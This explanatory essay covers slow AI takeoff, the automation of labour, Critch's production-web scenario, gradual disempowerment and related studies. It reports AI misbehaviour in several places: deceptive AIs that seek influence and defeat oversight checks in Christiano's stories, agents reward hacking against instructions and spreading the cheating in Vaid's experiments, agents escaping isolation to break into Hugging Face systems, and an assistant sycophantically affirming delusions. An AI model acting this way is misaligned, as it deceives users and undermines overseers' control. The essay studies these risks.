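# Slow AI takeoff and the economy that no longer needs human labour

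## Slow takeoff and what it means for labour to be a necessary input

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI able to do all the economically valuable work that people do. Most worry about AGI is that a single very capable system might pursue aims its makers never intended. A separate question is whether the economy as a whole could still end up serving people badly even if every AI did what its owner asked.

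Some writers think people could lose their influence over firms and states even if no machine rebels. In their account, a firm replaces its staff because machines do the work for less. Its competitors follow so as not to lose their customers, and governments replace clerks and soldiers so as not to fall behind other governments. Each decision benefits the person who makes it. But people have had influence largely because firms and states needed their work, and they may lose it once machines can replace them. The strength of this argument depends on how fast the change happens and whether production really can run without workers.

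### Slow takeoff

Researchers use "takeoff" to mean the transition from AI with little influence on the world to AI with overwhelming influence. The usual test for a slow takeoff comes from *Takeoff speeds* by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2018). A takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a four-year period that ends before the first one-year doubling starts. If the two periods could overlap, any one-year doubling would fall within a four-year doubling, and every takeoff would count as slow.

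An economy that doubles in four years grows about 19 percent a year, and one that doubles in a single year grows 100 percent. At a more familiar 3 percent a year, doubling takes more than twenty years. So a slow takeoff includes years in which AI is already transforming the economy but the most powerful systems do not yet exist.

Christiano expects this path because a somewhat worse AI is easier to build than a superb one. Somebody will therefore build it first, and he thinks it would already be useful enough to transform the world. Eliezer Yudkowsky disputes that an AI nearly as good as a superb one would have nearly as much effect. In their published exchange (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021), he points to chimpanzees, which share most of the human brain's design but have had almost none of the human impact. He also points to the regulation and reluctance that keep new technology out of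 the economy. He expects growth to stay at about 5 percent a year until a misaligned system kills everyone within seconds. If he is right, everyone will die before wages and political rights have time to erode or people have to adapt to life without jobs.

The word "slow" is misleading, because a slow takeoff in Christiano's sense could be over within several years, which is quick for a parliament that rewrites its tax code once in a generation. In the philosopher Nick Bostrom's older usage, which the research group AI Impacts sets beside Christiano's, a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries and a fast one minutes to days. The essay *slow takeoff is a terrible term for maybe even faster* adds that a smooth takeoff may even come sooner, since AI already in use helps to build better AI. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* reports a forecast of this kind by the researcher Tom Davidson,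 who expects it to take about three years to go from AI that can do 20 percent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to AI that can do all of them.

Christiano's threshold is also high enough that many workers could lose their jobs before it is met. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the AI company Anthropic's institute, models three scenarios for the United States up to 2030, without attaching probabilities to them. In the most extreme one, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed, and output grows by 15.4 percent a year, measured as a log change. By the same measure, output must grow by 17.3 percent a year for four years to double, and Christiano's test requires that doubling for the whole world.

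### Wages and the labour share

That extreme scenario also shows the difference between the wage and the labour share, which are easy to confuse. The wage is what a worker earns for a given amount of work. The labour share is the part of national income that goes to workers, and the capital share is the part that goes to owners of capital. The labour share equals the average wage times the amount of work done, divided by national income. If national income grows faster than total pay, the labour share falls even if the wage rises.

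In the scenario, labour's share of income falls from 60 to 45 percent, while output ends up 32 percent higher than it would have been without AI. Since 0.45 × 1.32 is about 0.60, workers as a group earn almost exactly what they would have earned anyway. The owners of capital collect the whole gain, and their income is 81 percent higher than it would have been. The average wage is 9.7 percent higher, but fewer people are in work. Cognitive workers earn 11.5 percent less than they would have without AI, while other workers, including electricians and builders, earn about 34 percent more.

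The fall in the labour share is a much safer prediction than the one about wages. When Korinek and colleagues vary how readily the economy can add machines, the average wage in the extreme scenario ranges from 9 percent below its no-AI path to 30 percent above it. The labour share falls in every run, to between 41 and 49 percent.

Growth theory supports the same conclusion. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) reviews economists' growth models and finds that fully automated production, in which machines also build more machines, would push the labour share towards zero under almost any standard assumptions. Total wages equal output multiplied by the labour share, so they could rise or fall as output soars and the share collapses. An earlier version (Trammell and Korinek, 2020) includes a possible future in which wages are very high but make up approximately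 zero percent of output.

### When production cannot do without workers

Trammell, in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, explains the mechanism with hammers and hands. A third hammer adds little for a person with two hands, and a glut of hammers makes hands more valuable. Labour is then a necessary input, meaning that without it production stops or cannot keep growing, however much there is of everything else. If robots can swing hammers themselves, hands are no longer necessary.

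Economists put a number on the difference with a production function, a formula that turns quantities of inputs into a quantity of output. A common one is

Y = (aK^r + (1 − a)L^r)^(1/r)

where Y is output, K is capital, L is labour, and a is a weight between 0 and 1. The parameter r sets how easily one input replaces the other. It does so through the elasticity of substitution, which equals 1/(1 − r): if machines become 1 percent cheaper relative to workers, firms raise the ratio of machines to workers by that many percent. Because the elasticity stays the same at every quantity of K and L, the formula goes by the name of constant elasticity of substitution, or CES. Below 1, capital and labour are gross complements. Above 1, they are gross substitutes. Competing firms pay each input what its last unit adds to output, which gives capital a share of income equal to

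aK^r / (aK^r + (1 − a)L^r).

In this example, a = 1/3 and a single worker starts with 1 unit of capital and ends with 100. At the start, output is 1 and capital's share is 33 percent, whatever the elasticity.

If the elasticity is 0.5, r is −1, and K^r falls from 1 to 0.01 as K grows from 1 to 100. The capital term in the formula falls to about 0.003, while labour's stays at 0.667, so capital's share drops to about 0.5 percent. If the elasticity is 2, r is 0.5, and K^r rises from 1 to 10. The capital term rises to 3.33, and capital's share rises to about 83 percent.

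Without the worker, the 100 machines produce nothing when r is −1. The labour term, (1 − a)/L, grows without limit as L approaches zero, and output is 1 divided by the sum of the two terms, so output falls to zero. When r is 0.5, the labour term itself falls to zero, and output drops from 16 units to (10/3)², or about 11.

The table gives the results with 100 units of capital and adds two cases. When the elasticity is 1, the formula becomes the Cobb-Douglas function, Y = K^a L^(1 − a). When the elasticity is infinite (r = 1), machines and workers are perfect substitutes.

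| Elasticity | Output with one worker | Capital share | Wage compared with the start | Output with no worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.49 | 0.5% | 2.2 times | 0 |
| 1 | 4.64 | 33% | 4.6 times | 0 |
| 2 | 16 | 83% | 4 times | 11.1 |
| Infinite | 34 | 98% | unchanged | 33.3 |

In the wage column, pay quadruples at an elasticity of 2, even though the worker's share of income falls from 67 to 17 percent. At 0.5, nothing can be made without the worker, but pay only slightly more than doubles because output can never exceed 1.5, however many machines there are.

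Being necessary gives workers leverage. If they all stopped work, the economy with an elasticity of 0.5 would produce nothing. It would lose about 31 percent of its output at an elasticity of 2, and 2 percent if capital and labour were perfect substitutes. In the Cobb-Douglas case, production still needs some labour, but Trammell and Korinek point out that more capital can raise output without limit, though ever more slowly.

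Wages hold up this well partly because the example has only two inputs and one way of using them. Trammell and Korinek describe two ways pay can fall. First, land or some other natural resource may be in fixed supply. As machines multiply, each further unit of capital or labour then adds less, and wages head towards zero if machines are perfect substitutes for workers. Second, robots may become so efficient that owners shift their capital out of the equipment people use and into more robots, leaving the remaining workers with less equipment.

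Most historical estimates put the elasticity between capital and labour below 1, but it isn't fixed. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) describes how AI could change it. Physical machines need instructions, which either people or AI can supply. In the first of three stages, people use AI as a tool. In the second, AI does some tasks alone while others still need a person. In the third, AI can replace people in every essential task. Machines and instructions may remain gross complements throughout, in which case production would still need thinking even after it no longer needed human thinking.

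High wages may bring on the last stage. Trammell and Korinek argue that once it is possible, at some cost, to build machines that do all work, rising wages will eventually make those machines worth buying, even if they never get cheaper. High wages in the middle of a slow takeoff are therefore weak evidence that labour will stay necessary.

In 1821, the economist David Ricardo gave up his earlier view that machines benefit every class. In "On Machinery", a chapter he added to the third edition of *On The Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* (Hollander, 2019), he conceded that machines are often "very injurious" to labourers, since the income of landlords and capitalists can grow while the fund that supports workers shrinks. He still opposed discouraging machinery, partly because it "cannot be worked without the assistance of men", so capital kept at home would always employ somebody.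 With AGI and capable robots, capital kept at home would no longer be guaranteed to employ anyone.

### Four things people get through work

In a slow takeoff, people could separately lose several things they now get partly through work, rather than losing everything at once as they would in a sudden takeover.

Income most obviously depends on labour, but ownership does too, since most people who own a house or a pension bought it out of wages. Trammell puts the proportion of Americans who have no wealth, or who owe more than they own, at about 25 percent. If income came only from capital, these people would start with no income.

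Political voice also depends partly on work. Workers can strike, and a government that relies on taxes from their pay and recruits soldiers from their families has practical reasons to keep them content. Trammell notes that highly concentrated ownership of capital would bring a worrisome concentration of political and military power, whatever its effect on incomes. Finally, work gives people a place in daily life, with fixed hours, colleagues, and somebody who needs the work done.

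Evidence about one of these tells us little about the others. Models of wages, or of demand for human carers and musicians, are about income. The landowners of the Industrial Revolution held a lot of property and did little of the work, so their history helps show whether ownership alone keeps people in control. Oil states are the closest thing to a test of whether people keep a political voice when the government doesn't need their work, because these governments get their revenue from a resource and can do without taxes on wages. A global tax on capital could pay people an income, and public funds like Alaska's and Norway's give citizens a claim on shared property, but neither gives people a sense of purpose. The best evidence about purpose comes from people who have lost their jobs and from trials that handed out cash, because a payment can replace a wage without filling the hours once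 spent working.

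## The production web: automated firms that trade with one another

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, the AI researcher Andrew Critch (2021) describes how an economy could push people out and eventually kill them without anyone intending it. "Multipolar" describes a world with many powerful actors rather than one dominant AI or state. Critch calls the firms at the centre of his story the production web.

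### From office software to a closed economy

The story begins with several technology companies selling ordinary business software that studies a firm's cash flows, workflows and messages and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers discover that the software can also manage their staff directly and settle quarrels, so firms use it to replace layers of management and sometimes the chief executive. Firms that keep people in charge decide more slowly and fall behind, which gives them a strong reason to automate too.

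The most automated firms then start to trade mainly with each other, because they negotiate faster and close more deals. They include suppliers of materials, property, construction and power, along with new manufacturers whose robots can build almost anything. Together they can make everything they need. One of them develops software that does engineering work, including upgrading the management software. Within a few years most firms in the web have replaced all their workers, who leave with generous retirement packages.

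People benefit at first because goods are plentiful and very cheap. Low prices also make the web hard to stop, because the main test in American competition law is whether consumers are worse off, and they aren't. Regulators can no longer trace the firms' payments after the firms abandon banks for digital currencies. Board members can't tell whether their companies serve people or merely keep them content. Each company roughly maximises production in its sector, but its exact objective is encoded in a trained network that nobody can interpret.

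By the time people agree that the firms are harming them, the factories are well defended and supply most of what people live on. The firms have less and less need to please anyone. They gradually use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which people need to survive but machines do not.

### An outcome that does not depend on who acts

Critch gives several versions of the story. In one, firms automate engineering before management. In another, banks automate to keep pace and regulators demand detailed reports. But some countries attract firms with looser rules, and stricter countries either relax their own or lose importance. A much faster version starts with software organisations that trade in a new digital currency, and it reaches the same end within a couple of years.

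He calls what the versions share a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning one that tends towards the same outcome whichever actors carry out its steps. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. The process is robust because if someone wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. It is agent-agnostic because anyone can walk in front. It may be easier to keep one person away from the restaurant by changing the whole group's mind than by changing only that person's.

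Competition sustains the production web. If one company refuses to automate, its rivals take its customers, and if a government shuts one company down, another fills the gap. Critch therefore thinks that making one company's AI safe would not be enough. He thinks people need both to give every actor a strong aversion to pushing humans aside and to weaken the competitive pressure itself. He also points out that some processes of this kind are good, and supports a proposal to have private regulators compete to find ways of controlling AI.

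The story depends on firms reliably adopting whatever is most efficient. One reader, who assigns the post to everyone he mentors, still found this unconvincing, because large firms can stay inefficient for a long time and customers may object to what automated firms do. Such friction would slow the process, but could stop it only if it persisted in every country and industry that matters.

### Related ideas from Alexander and Leggett

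Critch credits the blogger and psychiatrist Scott Alexander with an earlier form of the idea. In *Ascended Economy?* (2016), Alexander imagines a company that makes batteries for electric cars. Its inventor wants to improve the world, its workers want to support their families, and its chief executive wants a yacht. The company replaces all of them with software and robots, and each replacement raises profits. An automated investment fund then buys the company, which sells batteries for trucks that carry raw materials between other automated companies. The economy keeps growing, but its growth no longer has anything to do with what people want.

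The smallest such economy would have two firms. One turns steel into mining robots and the other uses mining robots to produce steel, and they could trade with each other forever.

Alexander himself gave a reason to doubt that this would happen. The first companies had to sell to people, later ones sold to companies that sold to people, and every chain of ownership ends with human shareholders, so a closed loop could form only by accident. He thought the most likely accident was drift through a long supply chain. If a hundred layers of companies separate a mine from the people it supplies, and each layer serves the next slightly wrongly, the mine may end up doing something nobody wants. For example, if each layer preserved 99 percent of what the next one wanted, only about 37 percent would be left after a hundred layers. This assumes that the errors compound and nobody corrects them, but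 customers who receive the wrong goods usually stop buying.

His scenario requires a slow takeoff, and he didn't expect it to come true, because he thought superintelligent AI would emerge in a laboratory before anyone could build an economy around it.

*Feeding the Beast* (Leggett, 2021) argues that the dangerous machine already exists in the corporate market, which Leggett treats as a computer that maximises the return to capital. He gives three reasons for this behaviour. Limited liability lets investors pool money while risking only their stake, so most care only about the return. Company law makes managers put shareholder value first, and those who pursue another aim may lose their jobs. Companies with higher returns attract more capital and expand. Leggett concludes that the market gives no weight to human life except where the return depends on it.

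So far the return has depended heavily on people, because companies needed workers and customers. Leggett also concedes that governments protect human welfare, though very imperfectly. His argument becomes much stronger if companies stop needing workers. Critch avoids calling a market an agent, because companies face the same pressure whether or not anyone thinks the market has a goal.

### How a gap in growth becomes a gap in power

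A made-up example shows how much competition could do without bankrupting any firm. Two groups of firms start at the same size. People oversee one group, which grows 3 percent a year, while the other is fully automated and grows 10 percent a year.

| Years | Overseen firms | Automated firms | Overseen share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 10 | 1.3 | 2.6 | 34% |
| 20 | 1.8 | 6.7 | 21% |
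| 30 | 2.4 | 17.4 | 12% |
| 50 | 4.4 | 117.4 | 3.6% |

After fifty years, the overseen group is 4.4 times its original size but makes up less than 4 percent of the economy. Its owners and workers may be richer than ever. This is relative disempowerment, in which people stay rich or grow richer while their share of economic influence shrinks.

It can lead to something worse if both groups need the same land, water or electricity. A group with 3.6 percent of the spending power can easily lose an auction to one with 96.4 percent. Even if the smaller group grows richer, it can buy less land if the price rises faster than its wealth. The farmland in Critch's story could pass to the machines through ordinary sales like these.

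The example also assumes that the gap lasts fifty years, that no government taxes the automated firms to support the others, and that the automated firms can finance their own growth. The result depends most of all on the size of the gap. If the overseen firms grew at 9.6 percent instead of 3, they would still hold about 45 percent of the economy after fifty years.

### A sudden end for human firms

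In the table the overseen firms lose ground smoothly. Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), in *Organizing Intelligence*, a theoretical paper from Google DeepMind, show how a small improvement in AI could instead wipe out human-only firms almost at once. They separate competence, meaning skill at particular tasks, from coordination, meaning how well workers keep up their output as a firm grows. In their main example, a firm with m workers produces this much per worker:

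L × e^(1.75m/(1 + m)) × (1 + m)^(c − 1)

L is the team's competence and c is its average coordination. The middle term is the gain from dividing up the work, which levels off as the firm grows. The last term is the effort of coordinating more people, which reduces output per worker whenever c is below 1. Output per worker therefore peaks at a certain firm size, which is six people when c is 0.75.

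The example has six coders, who score 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and six writers with the opposite scores. Competence is the harmonic mean of the team's two average skills, so one weak skill lowers it sharply. A coder working alone has a competence of 1.8. A team with equal numbers of coders and writers averages 5 in both skills, has a competence of 5, and produces 13.8 units per person.

The AI scores 4 at both tasks, which is worse than the balanced team. Running one copy costs 1 unit, and nobody will work for less than 1 unit. By the formula, an AI-only firm of the best size produces 12.2 units per copy when its coordination is 0.80 and 13.4 when it is 0.84. At both levels, all twelve specialists still have jobs. Just above 0.85, the AI firm produces more than the human team's 13.8, and all twelve specialists lose their jobs.

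The drop is sudden because people and AI work in separate firms that sell the same product. When they work in the same firm, the change can be gradual. In a second example, the AI coordinates almost as well as the best human coordinator and slowly gets better at the tasks. As it improves, one mixed firm gradually reduces its specialists from 4.58 (the model allows fractions) to none. Imas and colleagues prove more generally that jobs disappear gradually if mixed teams do better than separate ones, and all at once if they do worse. An economy close to the threshold could therefore change completely after an improvement too small to show up on any benchmark.

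They stress that these are results of a model, not forecasts. The 0.85 threshold comes from invented numbers, and they cite estimates of only 0.48 to 0.68 on the same scale for current teams of AI agents. At those values, doubling a team raises its output by roughly 40 to 60 percent.

The model also supports only the first half of Critch's story. It shows how human firms could vanish, but its AI firms still produce what customers will pay for, and the outcome maximises the total gain to everyone in the market. If AI coordination rises above 1, a single giant firm takes over any market that is large enough, leaving no web of firms. Imas and colleagues think regulation, rival AI providers and limits on capacity would probably prevent that.

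### Where would the resources go?

Paul Christiano objects to the second half of the story. He uses "alignment" to mean intent alignment, which he described in an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021) as an AI trying to do what its user wants. Critch expects companies to solve most of intent alignment because they have strong reasons to want AI that obeys them. Christiano replied that the story doesn't work if they do.

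Christiano argued that an aligned firm would also automate fully, join the web and produce as efficiently as it could. Competition explains why firms produce and invest so much, but it doesn't determine what happens to the proceeds. If each firm's AI serves its shareholders, the shareholders can spend the proceeds however they like. At some point in Critch's story, resources start going to things no shareholder wants, and Christiano asked which decision by which firm causes this. An aligned chief executive would tell the board where things were heading. When oxygen ran short, an aligned AI would work as hard to secure it as it had to build factories.

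He also thought that looking after people costs too little to decide who wins a competition. He estimated that if one investor saves 95 percent of their income and everyone else saves 99 percent, that investor's share of the economy falls by about half while the economy grows 10,000-fold. If wealth grows in proportion to the savings rate, the share falls by only about a third. In that case the investor's wealth grows at 9.6 percent when everyone else's grows at 10. Critch's story requires a much larger gap, closer to 3 percent against 10.

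Critch answered that alignment is a matter of degree and can weaken over time. At first the automated chief executive meets the board regularly, which keeps its decisions close to the board's wishes. But the meetings slow the company down, so the board tells it to act without consulting them. It may warn that its decisions will then match those wishes less closely, but the board tells it to go ahead. Every board wishes the others would stop, but they never reach an agreement, and antitrust law makes that harder. Critch added that simple aims, such as more production, would gradually win because firms can more easily strike deals over them than over complicated ones, such as protecting what people value.

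Christiano was not persuaded. He thought that a system that keeps its board happy from day to day, while knowing that its actions will lead to the board members' deaths, is a standard example of misaligned AI. He also asked why production-minded firms would cooperate with each other better than anyone else does. An American manufacturer that gave its methods to Chinese competitors would lose money, and competition would drive it out of business.

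The researcher Carl Shulman added that a few large states control most of the world's output and most of its AI industry. These states regulate companies and go to war over threats far smaller than human extinction, and their own aligned AI advisers would warn them of the danger. He thought reasonably good alignment between each AI and its user would remove most of the risk. Critch still put the chance of extinction through a race to the bottom between two or more cultures at 10 percent or more this century, compared with about 3 percent for a takeover by a single system.

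Christiano has written similar stories in which the AI is plainly misaligned. In *What failure looks like* (2019), society gets better at pursuing what it can measure, such as fewer reported crimes, and loses the ability to steer towards what it really wants, such as less crime. Some AI systems also learn to seek influence, behave well while they are weak, and join in turning on people during a crisis.

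Critch's post prompted Christiano to publish *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021), where "outer" means that the machines pursue what their training rewarded, but the training rewarded the wrong thing. In the story, people know the machines may deceive them, so they use more AI to build better sensors and checks. As AI does a growing share of all work, the checks eventually fail, and nobody can tell a good world from one that only looks good. Christiano deliberately made society more competent, and alignment harder, than he expects. In a talk, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, he said people might lose track because AI systems would be numerous and fast, and would have more data about their field than any person has seen. AI might also take over deciding where to use AI.

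The two men's stories look similar from the outside. Rohin Shah, who summarised both for other researchers, thought each required both misaligned machines and a failure by people to coordinate a response. He argued that neither story would be very plausible if either problem were much smaller.

That seems right for the ending in which everyone dies. Critch's boards stop meeting because of competition, but this is deadly only if an unsupervised AI drifts away from what the boards want. Competition makes misaligned AI much more dangerous because it gives companies a reason to use such systems before anyone has made them safe.

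### If every firm's AI is aligned

Even an AI perfectly aligned with its company's shareholders would have no duty to people who own no shares. If those people also lost their jobs, they would have nothing to sell, and the company could ignore them while its AI followed every instruction correctly.

A company can also harm its own shareholders while raising its share price. One participant in the exchange described a company that does this by poisoning the town where a shareholder lives. An AI that served her as a person would refuse to do this, unlike one that served the share price. An AI that served all the shareholders as people might still do it if most of them lived elsewhere and preferred the money. Pollution laws exist for this reason, and aligned AI would not make them less necessary.

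States compete too. In a scenario Critch describes, two countries deter each other with systems for detecting an attack, and a false alarm starts a war that kills everyone. The outcome is the same whether software launches the weapons or officials do so under orders to retaliate. An aligned AI should warn its government of the danger, but the government may accept the risk if it fears its rival more.

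Aligned AI makes the last part of the production web scenario unlikely, provided that shareholders keep real control of companies they no longer understand. But it doesn't prevent the earlier part, in which companies stop needing workers, because that requires only that each company's AI does its job well. The earlier part is enough to harm people who live on wages.

### Cheating in groups of AI agents

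The exchange left open whether a group can go wrong when each member behaves well alone. Vaid (2026) tested this in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, using AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks on their own. He ran 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents from six leading models, though about 80 percent of the agents ran on one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna.

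Each agent received a programming problem with one incorrect test, which correct code would always fail. The instructions prohibited tricks to pass the tests and required agents to report any task they couldn't complete. Among agents working alone, 7 percent cheated by writing code to produce the wrong answer the test expected.

Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of everyone's earlier code. When the record showed that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat, 94 percent of the agents who saw it cheated too, compared with 4 percent when the record held only honest work. Even when an AI reviewer in one experiment rejected all but one of 172 cheats, 34 percent of the agents who then saw them still cheated.

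Cheating could also start without an example to copy. In the first round, when the record was still empty, 33 percent of team members cheated. Vaid traced this to one sentence in their instructions about the system accepting code that passes the visible tests. When he gave that sentence to agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated.

He also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours, and planted one persistent cheater in each network. The share of agents who cheated rose from 11 to 30 percent over three rounds. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest. When honest agents posted warnings, the overall share reached only 12 percent after three rounds.

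These results support one of Critch's points, that testing agents one at a time can miss the problem. The same model, under the same rule, behaved very differently in a group. In a real incident in July 2026, agents also acted together in ways nobody had planned. Imas and colleagues recount that roughly 1,200 agents in a cybersecurity test, which were supposed to be isolated, found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face.

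But one result favours Christiano. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. In this setting, a well-behaved model was enough to stop the spread, but that may not hold elsewhere. Vaid cites another study in which an older Claude model copied cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did.

The experiments are not evidence about whole economies. Every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, and in most experiments Vaid planted the first cheat himself. The cheating didn't always last. When the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. The agents also had no customers, owners or rivals, and an honest agent lost nothing except the system's approval. Cheating spread because agents copied what they saw. None of the 17 experiments put an agent under the pressure that spreads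 automation in the production web, where firms that refuse to automate lose business.

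## Gradual disempowerment: how the economy and culture could stop serving people

Critch's production web is mostly about firms. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) extend the same worry to culture and the state. They argue that all three serve people fairly well today because none can run without people. AI could end that dependence even if it improves slowly and no AI system seeks power. Later that year, Kulveit and colleagues published a version at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, under a blunter title, *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*. An existential risk is one that threatens human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects.

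### The six claims

The argument runs as follows:

1. Economies, governments and other large systems broadly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees that this will continue.
2. People keep these systems in line partly through deliberate acts such as voting, and partly because the systems need human work and thought.
3. If the systems need people less, both kinds of influence weaken, and the results may drift away from what people want.
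4. Where a system already rewards something that is bad for people, AI may pursue the reward more effectively than people did.
5. The systems affect one another, so trouble in one can make trouble in the others worse.
6. If they all drift together, people will probably end up unable to command resources or influence events. In the worst case they could not even keep themselves alive.

The argument depends heavily on the claim that votes and property rights will lose their force once nobody needs human work. It depends much less on the claims that some incentives are harmful and that money influences politics, which few readers will dispute. Someone who thinks votes and property rights would keep their force anyway can accept most of the other claims and still expect people to stay in charge.

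The argument also depends heavily on the step from people having less influence to everyone permanently having none. Citizens have often lost influence and later won it back. Kulveit and colleagues reply that even the cruellest regimes of the past relied on people, which left those people some influence and caused the regimes to collapse eventually if they failed to meet basic human needs. A fully automated state would not rely on people in this way.

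### Explicit and implicit alignment

So far, alignment has mostly meant how well an AI does what its user wants. Kulveit and colleagues apply the word to whole economies and states, which are aligned to the extent that they produce what people want.

Explicit alignment comes from things people do on purpose, such as voting, striking, or choosing which companies to buy from. Implicit alignment comes from the system's need for people who are able and willing to work. A mine owner who cares nothing for miners still needs them alive, reasonably healthy and willing to go underground. If the mine uses complicated machinery, he also needs schools that teach people to read the manuals.

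Kulveit and colleagues think implicit alignment is hard to notice because nobody has ever seen a society without it. For the same reason, nobody knows how much it contributes to people being treated decently. It doesn't guarantee decent treatment, since plantation owners depended completely on slaves' labour and still brutalised them. Being needed seems to protect people best when they are also free to withhold their work.

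The two kinds of alignment overlap, because the power of strikes and votes also depends partly on people's work. Shoppers can influence companies only if they have money, and most people get theirs from wages. Mass unemployment could therefore weaken explicit alignment too, even if voting and property laws stayed the same.

### Why firms would hand over work and decisions

Competition would push firms to replace people, much as in the production web. Kulveit and colleagues add that AI is far easier to copy than human skill. A surgeon trains for more than a decade, and her skill is lost when she retires. Once a company has an AI that can do a job, it can run another copy for the price of the computing, so AI could take over an occupation in many places at nearly the same time.

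Regulation also favours AI over human workers. Employers usually have to pay a minimum wage and payroll taxes, limit working hours and follow rules on dismissal. Few of these rules have an equivalent for AI. If a worker and an AI do equally good work and cost the same before payroll taxes, the taxes make the worker more expensive.

People may also stop investing in skills before AI can replace those skills. Suppose a qualification costs $100,000 and raises pay by $10,000 a year. Over a thirty-year career it returns three times its cost, ignoring interest. If students expect AI to take over the job in eight years, they expect the qualification to return only $80,000, so they don't train for it. Employers who still need trained people then can't find them, and have another reason to buy AI. This can happen even if the students' forecast is wrong.

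People could then lose control over decisions. *Gradual disempowerment*, a guide from the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, describes a hypothetical financial firm whose AI trading systems beat human traders, so its competitors adopt AI too. Later, a company's board overrules its AI and the share price plummets because the AI had the better strategy. The first people to hand over decisions benefit, and nobody feels that they have lost power. Problems appear only when the AI systems keep pursuing measures of success that don't quite match what is good for people.

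Under relative disempowerment in the economy, people could live comfortably, with bigger houses and better medicine, while most production served automated firms that bought from each other. Absolute disempowerment means people can no longer secure even their basic needs or affect decisions about them, for instance because machines outbid them for land and energy.

It is less clear why people would lose control of the money. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a sceptical essay, accepts that human wages would disappear but points out that the income must still go to somebody. If AIs earn no wages, it all goes to the owners of capital, who are human. If AIs do earn wages, companies could create so many of them that competition would push their pay down to the cost of running them, and governments could tax whatever was left. Rob Wiblin made a similar point when he interviewed David Duvenaud,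 who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, saying it isn't obvious that people would have less income if they own and operate all the AIs.

This objection defeats the economic argument on its own. As Christiano said of the production web, competition doesn't determine who gets the proceeds. But the objection holds only for people who own something, and according to the essay, economic power is likely to end up with a small part of humanity. Those owners would lose control too only if they stopped deciding what their wealth is used for, which might happen if AI changed what they wanted.

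### Culture without human hosts

Every religion, song and political idea has so far needed people to remember it and pass it on. Kulveit and colleagues think this has limited how harmful ideas could become, since an idea that ruined everyone who believed it soon had nobody left to spread it. The limit was never strict, and ideologies have still driven people to suicide and genocide.

AI weakens this limit. If AI systems write articles, recommend them and discuss them with one another, an idea can keep spreading even if it harms people. Culture could also change faster, leaving people less time to notice that a new habit is hurting them.

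Commercial incentives make this worse. Media companies already profit from holding people's attention, and 80,000 Hours expects them to use AI to make entertainment more addictive. The same techniques could then be used to influence elections. AI can also replace friends and partners, so people might get fewer of their opinions from each other and more from a company's product.

In relative cultural disempowerment, people might enjoy better films and music than ever but make only a small share of them and have little influence over which beliefs and customs spread. Absolute cultural disempowerment would mean a culture that led people to harm themselves or left them too confused to understand what was happening and object to it.

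*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* replies that people would still be the audience for culture. They would have most of the money, and few would pay for an ideology that called for their death. If AI exploited some people, they would visibly do badly, and others would copy those who were flourishing. The essay concedes that this argument is not conclusive.

*Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement*, by another of the paper's authors, argues that almost all purely economic solutions ignore where people's preferences come from. If people learn what to want from a culture made by AI, they may keep paying for it even when it harms them. Copying those who flourish works only while enough people live differently for anyone to see the contrast.

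### Disempowerment in conversations with Claude

Researchers can measure whether people reward AI that harms their judgement. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic, and the other two, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, also co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*.

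They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that the person has false beliefs, makes value judgements that are not really their own, or acts against their own values. In their example, someone is deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI might convince him that the forest is only scrubland, pressure him into putting the economy first when he cares more about wildlife, or misstate his view in a letter it writes for him to the council.

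The researchers could rarely tell from a transcript what someone values, so they mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, and a stronger one, Claude Opus 4.5, rated that potential in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. More than 95 percent of its ratings were within one level of a human's rating. This is a loose standard, because with only four levels, random guesses would come that close at least half the time.

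Severe cases were rare. The most common, a severe potential to distort someone's view of reality, appeared in 0.076 percent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At 100 million conversations a day, that would still be 76,000 cases. About 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had a moderate or severe potential for some kind of disempowerment, compared with less than 1 percent of those about software development.

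Claude did this more often by agreeing too readily with what users already believed than by inventing facts, which it rarely did. In some of the severe cases, it agreed with users who believed they were prophets or were being stalked by intelligence agencies. In others, it wrote entire romantic exchanges for users, who sent the messages with little or no change.

Some users showed signs of actual harm. In 0.048 percent of conversations, a user seemed to have adopted a false belief, and some of these users ended relationships or filed documents because of it. In 0.018 percent, a user had acted against their own values, and people who had sent messages drafted by Claude wrote things like "it wasn't me". The researchers found no clear case in this sample of a user taking on a value judgement that wasn't theirs, but they could detect one only if the user recognised it and said so in the same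 conversation.

The most worrying result comes from a separate set of conversations that users had rated. Those with a moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a higher share of thumbs-up than average, as did those in which users had come to believe something false. Ratings were well below average when users had acted against their values or taken on value judgements that weren't their own, often because they already regretted it. Users apparently can't be relied on to give an AI low ratings for misleading them, because they often don't know that it has.

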